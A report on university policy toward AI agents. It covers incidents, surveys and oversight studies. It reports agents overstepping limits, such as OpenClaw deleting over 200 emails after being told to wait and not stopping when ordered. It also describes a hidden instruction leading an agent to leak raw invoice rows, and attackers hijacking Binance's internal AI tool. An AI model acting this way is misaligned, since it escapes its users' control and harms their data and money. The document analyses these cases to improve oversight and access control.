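Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried the OpenClaw agent for weeks on a test inbox where mistakes would matter little, and it did well. She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval. Yue sent it messages ordering it to stop, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as frantic pleading, but she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

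Yue suspects that the size of the real inbox caused the failure. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text and continues from the shorter version, which is called context compaction. An instruction to wait for approval can get lost in the compression. Yue isn't certain, though. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but might have missed one.

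If Yue is right about compaction, more weeks with the test inbox would not have revealed the problem, because the inbox was too small to trigger it. A university could make the same mistake by approving an agent after a trial on a dummy course with five students.

Yue and Lemkin had both asked to approve each step, but neither got the chance, because each relied on the model to retain and follow that instruction. An email service could enforce the same restriction by letting an agent read and label messages but not delete them. An agent that lost the instruction would then get an error message if it tried to delete one.

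It is unclear whether Yue recovered the emails. Retellings also exaggerated the damage. The following week at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade show in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox", Fortune (2026) reported. Yue blamed herself, calling the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. That seems harsh, because it is difficult to name a precaution she had skipped, apart from giving the agent less access. Baum and colleagues would still expect her to explain what happened.

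Whether a ban would have prevented this depends on its wording. Most employers' rules would not have covered the inbox if it was private. A rule about login sessions might also have missed it, since OpenClaw can reach a mailbox with a token instead of an open browser session. Helsinki's conditions for research fit the case better. The test inbox would probably have met them if its contents were harmless, and the real inbox would not have. Running the agent on a separate Mac mini made little difference, because that protects the files on the user's other machines but not an account the user has connected to the agent.

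UCLA Health may have been referring to Yue when it justified its own ban by noting that even AI professionals had "fallen victim to these tools' unpredictability".

### A harmful package in a trading program

In another case from 2026, the people who lost money had given the AI no access. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus co-wrote a change to a program that trades cryptocurrency by itself. The change added a package (ready-made code from an outside source) that contained malware linked to a North Korean group. The malware gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds.

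The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details, and it doesn't identify who reviewed the change before it was added. The model apparently mistook a harmful package for an ordinary one, as human programmers also do. Nobody seems to have taken control of the model.

A rule about login sessions hardly applies to a model that helps write code. A second person who had to check every new package might have caught this one. The case resembles that of the eighty marks in that a lecturer's students would also be harmed by an agent they never agreed to.

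### The Binance theft

In the Binance theft, attackers hijacked an AI tool that the company had chosen. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, mainly by tricking engineers into installing malware. On 20 October they used one engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to attack the service that signs withdrawals.

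The attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency, XRP, within four minutes. Binance noticed late that day, and the attackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first withdrawal, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

Customers did not bear the loss. Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all of it, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. Most of the stolen money was still missing on 3 November, by which time partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance apologised. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

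Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the internal AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. His account is better than that of Landymore (2026), who blames engineers who let AI write software from loose instructions in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. The first engineer did pick up the malware while trying to install an AI coding tool, but a malicious advertisement could have caught someone looking for any program, and Binance found that infection and replaced the computer.

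Since the tool was Binance's own, a ban on personal agents such as OpenClaw would not have stopped the attackers from using it. A rule against agents working under employees' logins could have mattered only if the tool worked that way. The attackers had also stolen credentials. Limits on what the tool could access seem more relevant. On 28 November, Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now restrict people to the information their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). That report doesn't directly connect the looser permissions to the theft.

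The same risk applies to a university that follows Wharton's advice and builds an approved route for agents. If the approved agent can reach the marks system, the staff directory and the finance system, an intruder on one lecturer's laptop may be able to use the agent to reach all three.

### Comparing the incidents

| | Replit | Yue's inbox | Trading program | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access did the AI use? | Apparently its own, from the platform | Yue's, to her mailbox | Probably a developer's, to the code | Unclear; the attackers worked from an engineer's computer |
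| What was its task? | Build a web app | Suggest emails to delete | Help write software | Whatever the attackers wanted |
| Did anyone approve its steps? | Lemkin asked to, but nothing enforced it | Yue asked to, but nothing enforced it | Unknown | Nobody entitled to |
| Who noticed? | Lemkin, on returning | Yue, as it happened | Unknown | Binance, after withdrawals began |
| Was the harm reversed? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | For customers, yes; for Binance, partly |
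| Who answered for it? | Replit | Yue | Unclear | Binance |
| Would a ban on borrowed logins have prevented it? | No | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably not |

The first two incidents were errors that involved no attacker. In the trading program, an attacker supplied the harmful code and the model helped let it in. The Binance incident was the only one in which somebody took over an AI tool and directed it. Only Yue's agent clearly belongs to the class of personal tools that Helsinki and the Chinese authorities restricted.

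Those institutions worry most that an attacker will hijack an employee's personal agent and use it to enter the employer's systems, which did not happen in any of the four incidents. Such an attack is clearly possible, since Trail of Bits demonstrated working attacks on AI browsers and German officials found malware in OpenClaw skills. But for now the bans are based on those findings and on reasoning about access, much more than on known losses.

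The incidents also barely test Wharton's argument about accountability. Lemkin and Yue each knew at once that an agent had done the damage, because they had started it themselves and nobody else was using the account. Wharton's argument concerns cases where a university finds a wrong mark months later and can't tell from the log whether a person or an agent entered it.

### Salt Security's survey

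Four incidents are too few to show how often agents misbehave. The most quoted figure comes from a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Security, which sells protection for the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reported the result in November, and its headline was that half of companies confirm unauthorised actions by AI agents.

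In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 49.8% of respondents knew or suspected that in the past 12 months an agent had "taken an action that your organization did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". Salt doesn't say how many had confirmed a case, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of respondents with a confirmed incident. Salt did separate confirmed from suspected cases in a different question. About 33% had found an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server, and 54% had either found or suspected one, so about two-fifths of the larger group had only a suspicion.

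The question is also very broad. An agent chooses its own steps, so it constantly does things that nobody explicitly authorised. If the lecturer's agent opened the staff directory to check the spelling of a name, an administrator could truthfully answer yes, even though it did no harm.

Salt's breakdown is more informative. Respondents could report several kinds of action, and the last column converts Salt's figures into shares of everyone surveyed.

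| What the agent did | Share of those who answered yes | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Called an outside service or made a transaction | 53.9% | About 27% |
| Changed settings or permissions | 49.7% | About 25% |
| Modified or deleted data | 41.9% | About 21% |
| Reached data it should not have had | 32.5% | About 16% |

About one in five survey respondents knew or suspected that an agent had unexpectedly altered or deleted data. The results don't include how much data was affected or whether anyone restored it.

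Only 17.5% said their organisation could automatically stop an agent that was misbehaving in live use. Another 56.1% could step in by hand within minutes, but that may be too slow. Yue also stepped in by hand, and emptying five of Binance's wallets took only four minutes.

Records of agents' actions were also poor. Only 12.5% could consistently trace all their agents' actions from the first instruction to the outcome, and 64.5% would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar weakness in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, citing research by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor.

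Salt has an interest in these results. It published the survey on 13 October (Radar Digital, 2026) and announced a new defence product for its agent security platform on 28 October (Salt Security, 2026). Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* also warns that the sample doesn't represent all organisations that use agents. Salt says that 95.8% of the attack attempts it analysed came from signed-in sources and that these are "increasingly rogue agents", but it doesn't say how many were agents. The figure does support the more modest claim that a valid login is poor evidence that a request is safe.

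Other surveys have the same weakness. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organizations had agents exceed their intended scope. Zenity, which sells AI security software, commissioned that research. The security company Token paid for an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals and helped write the questions. Together with Delinea's, these surveys make it likely that unexpected behaviour by agents is common, but they provide much less evidence about how serious it is.

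### What nobody has counted

No published figure gives the rate of harm per use, and the surveys can't supply one because they record only whether an incident happened at all. Suppose an organisation's 200 employees each give an agent five tasks on each of 250 working days, or 250,000 tasks a year. If the agent does something unauthorised once in 100,000 tasks on average, independently each time, the organisation should expect two or three such events a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. An agent that failed a hundred times as often would cause about 250 events a year, but the survey would almost certainly record the same "yes".

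The known incidents are also a skewed sample. Lemkin and Yue both posted about theirs on X, and Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion. All three noticed because something valuable had disappeared. If an agent entered eighty marks from the wrong column, they would still look normal, and the lecturer might learn of the mistake only if a student complained. Errors that change a record without deleting it are probably much more common than the published cases suggest.

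Universities have reported very little misuse by agents. Helsinki found OpenClaw on its computers but no damage, and Missouri's account of Comet grading work in Canvas is second-hand. Perhaps few agents have done serious harm at universities, but such harm would be hard to find where logs record an agent's actions as the lecturer's own, and staff who have broken a rule have reason to keep quiet. A university could learn more by letting staff report agents' mistakes without penalty and by counting the tasks that went well.

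## Universities that allow agents if a person approves and watches

Staff can openly report an agent's mistakes only if their university allows them to use agents. The University of Vermont allows agents if users review their work before, during and after the task. Stanford University, the University of Kansas and the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota also allow agents under human oversight, with different limits. All four rely on a person noticing when an agent is about to do something wrong, but recent experiments cast doubt on whether people usually do.

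### Vermont's conditions

The University of Vermont requires human oversight for high-impact actions, which it lists as data changes, external communications, financial or operational actions, and system changes. Users should approve these actions before they happen. A checklist of seven questions helps users prepare, including what could go wrong if the agent misunderstands the task and whether anyone can review its activity afterwards. The university is stricter in *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, where it forbids unsupervised actions involving sensitive data, money or system changes and tells users to supervise anything that could affect another person.

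Entering a mark changes data, involves a student record and affects a student, so a lecturer at Vermont who wanted an agent to enter marks would need an approved tool, explicit approval to give it student records, and a chance to review the marks before the agent saved them. Vermont doesn't specify whether the lecturer must approve each mark separately or could approve the whole list at once.

Vermont's condition has the widest reach and the gentlest wording. It asks users to "consider whether" an agent is the right tool if they can't maintain effective oversight. A lecturer who wants an agent to enter marks overnight can't maintain that oversight, so on a strict reading the lecturer should type them in. But Vermont gives no test of effective oversight and leaves the judgement to the user, who may be the last to notice that it has lapsed.

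### Stanford, Kansas and St. Thomas

In *Responsible Agentic AI*, Stanford asks for approval and also restricts the tools an agent may use. It advises blocking tools that send email, change calendars, spend money or post on the web unless the user needs them and has approval. It also recommends a trial run where possible, then small batches. For example, a lecturer with eighty marks to enter could have the agent enter five, then check them. If the agent had used the wrong column, the lecturer would have only five marks to correct.

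Stanford also asks people to disclose what an agent did when it significantly influenced their work, and to document the tool, its data sources and the human review. The university learns from the disclosure that an agent was involved, although disclosure doesn't prevent errors.

The University of Kansas tells users to watch an agent closely and stop it immediately if it opens unexpected sites, handles sensitive data or starts making unintended changes. Even when someone is watching, agents may not control active sessions in critical platforms, including clinical, HR, finance and research systems. Kansas thus applies something like Wharton's rule where mistakes would do the most harm. Its list of critical platforms is open-ended and doesn't name the marks system. Departments that want to automate grading are told to seek a documented review first.

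Kansas recommends Microsoft's Copilot Studio for agentic work. It has a supervision feature, which Microsoft describes as prerelease, that lets the agent ask a designated person when it needs confirmation. The agent therefore seems to decide what needs approval, which Wharton considers inadequate unless somebody has accepted the risk.

The fourth university sorts AI tools by what they can do, in University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026).

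| Tier | What the AI can do | Human approval | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | Answer questions and generate content | None needed, since it can't act | Light |
| 2. Assisted | Make recommendations and automate a little inside enterprise software | Required | Rules on access to information |
| 3. Agentic | Run workflows, possibly through files or browser sessions | Required, with limited autonomous actions | Rules on actions |
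| 4. Autonomous | Coordinate work across several university systems | Little or none during the work | Rules on actions, plus executive review |

An agent in a lecturer's browser would fall into the third tier, so St. Thomas can let it use the lecturer's login under supervision. A tool may change tier when its maker adds a feature, which avoids the problem Mid Sweden has with a fixed list of browsers. In the top tier, senior staff decide on the system as a whole, instead of a person approving each action. This is realistic because nobody could follow every action there, but the systems with the most reach get the least supervision while they run.

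### How often people approve and switch approval off

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. But many users have skipped review for at least some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

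Users switch approval off more often as they gain experience. According to notes by jc-aiwiki on an earlier Anthropic study, use of full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750.

Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. In such answers, people probably overstate how careful they are.

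One reason for these habits is the number of approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had enabled automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems.

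### Whether reviewers catch bad actions

Researchers can only find out whether people review well by giving them requests they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

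Anthropic published this result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a lecturer handling a class's marks. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

People outside the software industry did better, but still approved many actions that overreached. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, or 40.3%.

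Some of those approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers wouldn't mind. Excluding that call, participants still approved about 32% of the overreaching actions. Twelve let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

An approval prompt that shows only the next step can also hide what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary. Similarly, an agent could paste the class list into a feedback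 file and then ask the lecturer for permission to send the feedback.

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions, the exact details of the action and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. People who saw all of this plus a sentence stating what the steps added up to approved 24.2%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

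Better information therefore seems to help, but it slows people down. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds when the prompt stated the consequence. At the slower speed, the lecturer would need about 44 minutes to approve eighty marks, probably longer than typing them would take. The volunteers also had much more reason to be suspicious than a lecturer who has already approved sixty correct marks, because half of what they saw was unsafe.

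People who check the finished work can also miss errors and still feel confident in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed this hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Marks from the wrong column would also pass the marks system's check, and the lecturer might feel just as sure of them.

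Most of this research concerns software, and a shell command is harder to judge than a student's name and mark. The lecturer may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, but only by comparing each entry with the spreadsheet. Showing the agent's steps more clearly may not be enough to make people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

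Judging by these results, human approval is a weak filter for routine requests. The automated check did far better in Anthropic's test, but in an earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic also warned against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### How errors add up over a long run

Suppose an agent takes *n* actions and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors. On average, *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors get through. With 200 actions, a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches half the errors, that is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 error.

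The table uses the same illustrative rates for runs of different lengths. Its last column assumes that the reviewer tires, catching half the errors in the first 50 actions and a fifth of later errors.

| Actions | Errors made | Errors that get through | Chance of at least one | Errors that get through if the reviewer tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.5 |
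| 200 | 2 | 1 | 63% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% | 7.9 |

A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past the reviewer. If the error rate fell to 0.1% and the user responded by giving the agent 2,000 actions instead of 200, one error would still get through on average. The reviewer might also catch a smaller share of the errors because they see so few.

A second review helps if it's independent of the first. If approval catches half the errors and a later check catches half of the remainder, together they catch 75%. In a run of 200 actions with two errors, an average of 0.5 errors would get through instead of one. This is why Vermont advises reviewing before, during and after. But a later check is useful only for actions the lecturer can undo, such as entering a wrong mark that no student has seen. It also doesn't help if the lecturer has misunderstood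 which column is final, because they'll make the same mistake both times.

The model's main weakness is that it treats errors as independent. An agent that reads the wrong column makes eighty errors with one cause, and a lecturer who spots the cause catches all of them. The model also treats every error as equally serious, although one email containing the class list could do more harm than several wrong marks.

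### Approving each step, approving a plan, and watching

When a person has to approve each step, the agent stops before every action and can't continue until they agree. If it were entering the marks, the lecturer would get eighty requests, each with a student number and a value. The lecturer could catch the 85 that a student obtained with a hidden instruction, but only by looking up that student's real mark. The software also has to enforce the pause, which it didn't for Lemkin or Yue.

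One way to approve an agent's work is to have it set out a plan, which the person agrees to once. A plan for entering students' marks might name the column, match students by number, and leave unmatched rows blank. The lecturer could spot a wrong column by reading one line. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more critically. However, many of the rejections may come from users who preferred another approach.

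An agent's plan can't include instructions that the agent hasn't read yet. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of oversight with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that occurred.

Standing rules, which also have users decide before the agent starts, worked worse in Yan's experiment. Thirty-five participants each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

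One form of oversight lets the agent continue unless the person watching interrupts it. This takes the least time when all goes well, and many people prefer it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But not interrupting counts as approval, so a lecturer who looks away for a minute has approved whatever the agent does in that minute. The person also needs a way to stop the agent immediately, which Yue lacked.

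A sensible arrangement combines three safeguards that *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends: a preview of the plan, confirmation before irreversible or unusual steps, and a way to interrupt. The paper also favours drafts and recoverable deletion, so that mistakes can still be corrected later. For low-risk browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough. A lecturer entering marks could approve the column and the matching rule, let the agent fill in the marks as a draft, check a sample, and press the final button personally. This would replace eighty routine decisions with a few that need thought.

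### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Wer überwacht die KI?* (Schöbel, 2026) explains this requirement for German universities. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must both understand the system and be allowed to correct its errors.

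Legal writers distinguish three arrangements. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system, and a human "in command" also decides when and how to use it. The Act doesn't name any of them, but commentators generally read it as requiring a human in command. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each step, and the oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

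The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. If the lecturer stopped a marks agent halfway, a safe state would presumably include a clear record of which forty students it had done. Schöbel also writes that proper monitoring means actual control, and that simply approving decisions isn't enough. On that reading, an approval button wouldn't satisfy the law if the person pressing it hadn't checked what they were approving.

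Most of the agents that universities worry about probably fall outside this duty. Schöbel's examples of serious consequences are refusing someone a place on a course and failing them in an exam. An agent that decided the marks for the essays could well be high-risk, but one that copied marks the lecturer had already decided, or sorted the lecturer's email, probably wouldn't be. The European Parliament and the Council have agreed to delay the duties for education until December 2027. Until then, even a European university that wants staff to supervise agents has to write most of the rules itself, as Vermont has done.

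### Whether supervised use teaches people to supervise

Allowing agents under these conditions may be worthwhile even if approval catches few errors. Defenders of the policy can argue that people learn to supervise agents by using them, and that the university can still see how agents are used if it permits them.

There is some evidence that people can learn to find faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. Stronger programmers were better at finding faults, but people who often used agents in daily life were no better than people who rarely did. Knowing the subject and finding out what one had missed seem to help more than practice with agents.

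The lesson may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a failure they could see, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the decline among Anthropic's testers.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people how they would respond to various agent failures. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards clearer instructions and more manual checking. The first group may have had the better idea, because a permission limit still works when the user stops paying attention.

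In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight needs. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to take over. For example, a lecturer who never handles the marks may stop noticing that 46 is an odd mark for a strong student. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate the job of overseeing agents, preserve staff expertise, and train people to recognise fatigue. They also want developers to add pauses that make the user think.

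A university could act on both findings by giving staff a practice course with ten wrong marks in it and showing them afterwards which ones they had approved. Much less evidence supports permitting agents and hoping that staff will learn to catch errors through experience.

A more convincing argument for allowing agents is that the university can see how people use them, though nobody has tested this here. A ban gives staff a reason to hide an agent, whereas a lecturer at Stanford who disclosed using an approved one would be following the guidance. The university could then learn which tasks people give to agents and which go wrong, though this would still depend on people being honest.

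A university that permits agents also has work to do. The Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that oversight shouldn't rest on individual users alone. Someone has to read the logs, collect the reports and keep up with software changes. So far Vermont lists technical settings for one agent, Claude Code. In late October, Anthropic announced that its automated check would replace approval prompts by default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. Administrators can choose a different default for Claude Code, but if they don't, users may expect approval requests that no longer appear.

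## Giving agents an identity of their own instead of a borrowed login

A person who approves an agent's steps misses many of its errors, so it would help if the marks system blocked anything the lecturer had not authorised. It can't do that when the agent uses the lecturer's login. Under delegated access, the agent has its own identity and presents proof that the lecturer has authorised it to do a particular job. Wharton wants agents to use a separate route of this kind, and providing one in every system would largely resolve its complaint about records.

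### A token that names the lecturer and the agent

South calls the current practice impersonation and wants to replace it with explicit delegation. The proposal builds on OAuth, a framework that already lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The app receives an access token and sends it with each request.

A simplified token for the eighty marks might look like this:

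```
{
  "iss":   "university-sign-in",
  "sub":   "lecturer-4182",
  "act":   { "sub": "marks-agent-07" },
  "aud":   "marks-system",
  "scope": "marks:write:HIST204",
  "exp":   "7 December 2026, 15:00"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the lecturer, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The other fields specify which service issued the token, which single system should accept it, what the agent may do there, and when the permission ends. The issuer signs the token cryptographically, so the signature would become invalid if the agent added a second course to the token.

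| What the marks system can establish | Lecturer's login session | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority applies | The lecturer's | The lecturer's |
| Who sent the request | Unknown | The marks agent |
| What the sender may do | Anything the lecturer may do | Write marks in one course |
| When access ends | When the session ends | At 15:00, or earlier if someone withdraws it |
| What the log can record | The lecturer entered 64 | The marks agent entered 64 for the lecturer |

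### From consent to revocation

The lecturer's part in this could be short:

1. The lecturer signs in to the university's identity provider, which shows which agent wants access and for what, and agrees.
2. The identity provider issues a token whose scope covers this task and nothing else.
3. It sets a time limit, perhaps an hour.
4. The marks system checks every request against the token, and refuses to change a mark in another course even if the lecturer teaches it.
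5. It logs the lecturer and the agent beside each new mark.
6. The lecturer or the IT department can revoke the access before the hour is up.

Giving an agent its own identity helps only if that identity can be traced to whoever runs the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) let any program register itself with a server and obtain credentials, with no link to a developer or organisation. South considers this a serious flaw. A university would need to register its agents and give each one an owner, so that staff who see "marks-agent-07" in a log can find out who runs it.

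Step 4 requires the marks system to process the token, which many older systems can't do. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them. The gateway would check the agent's token, then exchange it for a credential the old system accepts. The university would have to keep the gateway's logs too, since the old system might record only the older credential.

An agent may also need access the lecturer did not foresee, such as to the class list to identify a student who appears twice. A standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets it ask for approval through the lecturer's phone and work on other rows while it waits.

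A service can often verify the signature on an agent's token without contacting the issuer, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider notify other systems quickly, but only if they support it. South therefore also suggests limiting how many operations a token allows. If an agent changes two marks a second and the revocation takes five minutes to reach the marks system, the agent could make 600 changes. A token limited to eighty changes would stop it at eighty, but would not prevent it from making all eighty in the wrong column.

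Cancelling a token also leaves the agent's registration in place. If the agent is compromised, or the lecturer leaves the university, the IT department needs to remove the agent's identity from every connected system, much as it closes a former employee's accounts.

### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the marks agent asks a second agent to compare the finished marks with the spreadsheet. The checker needs to read marks but not change them. Its permissions should fit inside the marks agent's, which should fit inside the lecturer's:

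checker's permissions ⊆ marks agent's permissions ⊆ lecturer's permissions

Engineers call this narrowing "scope attenuation." The marks agent can ask the identity provider to exchange its token for a weaker one, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. With other tokens, called Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add a restriction without contacting the issuer, and the checker can't remove it. These are faster but harder to revoke, because the issuer may not know who holds the restricted copies. In either case, the marks system must be able to verify the whole chain back to the lecturer.

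Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't always limit the task as a whole. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each with the same permission. Both stay within their limits, but together they can buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Retries cause a similar problem. A shop can recognise a repeated order by its identifier, but an agent that gets no reply may split the order or try another shop, and the new requests won't match the old one.

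Agents that serve several people at once can also reveal information to people who aren't allowed to see it. South describes a chief financial officer's agent answering questions in a group chat, where it might reveal salaries that only the officer may see. A lecturer's agent could similarly reveal marks in a chat with teaching assistants. The token would correctly name the lecturer, but the agent would have no standard way to restrict its answers to what everyone in the chat may know.

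### What the November review leaves open

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 review covers research on writing policies, identifying agents, checking their actions and controlling where data goes. The parts that depend on cryptography are well developed. A service can verify who is acting, and a token can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has. A year earlier, South found that existing standards already worked well for an agent using several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. Entering eighty marks in a university's own system is that kind of task, so the main obstacle is building the connection.

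Limits can get lost on the way from the lecturer's approval to the marks system. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then checks the credential correctly and lets the agent write to Bob. They express the requirement as a relation between sets, which in simplified form is:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the user approved

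Suppose the lecturer teaches two other courses, with 60 and 40 students, and the marks system offers only a general permission to change marks. The token would then allow changes to 180 students' marks, although the lecturer approved changes for only 80. A university that adopted delegated access with such coarse permissions would get better records but only slightly better limits on what the agent can do. This is a realistic worry, because Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP's current authorisation standard as coarse-grained.

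They also want agents to choose plans that need less access. An agent could match students by number, using only the spreadsheet and the course page, or by name, which might require the student directory. Each permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan even though the task doesn't require it. A system that grants whatever the plan needs would then give the agent more access than the task requires, so the agent should first look for a plan that fits the access it already has.

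The effect of revoking an agent's access depends on how far its work has gone. Revocation can stop the agent from reading more records, but it can't recall an email that has reached its recipient. If the marks system has received a change but not confirmed it, revoking the agent's token doesn't cancel the change, and the lecturer still has to find out whether it went through.

### Birmingham's approved connections

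The University of Birmingham is building agents on its own AI platform, NebulaOne, and connecting them to other systems through MCP. Its IT innovation team has committed to six rules:

- each connection gets the minimum access it needs;
- connections can only read data unless someone has assessed and approved a case for writing;
- people approve actions according to their risk, and approve the riskiest ones outside the chat;
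- filters check what goes into and comes out of each connection;
- the user's own access limits apply at every stage;
- the university logs the whole process.

A lecturer at Birmingham might therefore get an agent that can read marks long before one that can enter them. The team would first consider how much damage an agent could do by entering marks. Having the lecturer approve changes on a separate screen outside the chat is a useful precaution, because the screen can show the actual change instead of the agent's description of it.

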